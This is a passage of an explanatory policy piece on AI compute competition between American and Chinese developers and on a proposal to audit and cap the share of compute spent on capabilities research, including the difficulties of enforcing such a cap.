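Someone looking only at the number of months would think little had happened. The example understates how well the follower would do, since in practice it would learn some of the leader's new methods and have capable models of its own to help. DeepSeek and Moonshot can also use AI for research, but they would be using weaker models on fewer chips, and would have to divert those chips from training or from customers.

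The same competition for chips exists inside American companies, but they are getting a larger share of the supply. The leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects they may take a much larger share within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world total has grown. After that, they could add compute only as fast as factories make chips. Many organisations could still carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but fewer could run a research programme at the leaders' scale.

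Some people who want to slow AI down have begun to target research compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies report how they divide their compute between customers, safety work and capabilities research, and that independent auditors check the reports. Companies would then cap the share for capabilities research, which is 64 per cent in their invented example, and move the excess to customers and safety work. They estimate very roughly that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too little by itself, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

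A cap on research compute would still apply if developers stopped making large training runs, unlike the older thresholds. But enforcing it requires much more knowledge of what companies are doing. An inspector can count chips from delivery records and electricity bills, but these don't show whether a chip is being used to serve customers or to test a new algorithm, so auditors would have to work inside the company. The cap also has to cover rivals. If American companies limited capabilities research to 15 per cent of their compute and Chinese ones did not, a Chinese laboratory with a fifth of an American company's chips would have the larger research effort if it used more than three-quarters of them for that research.
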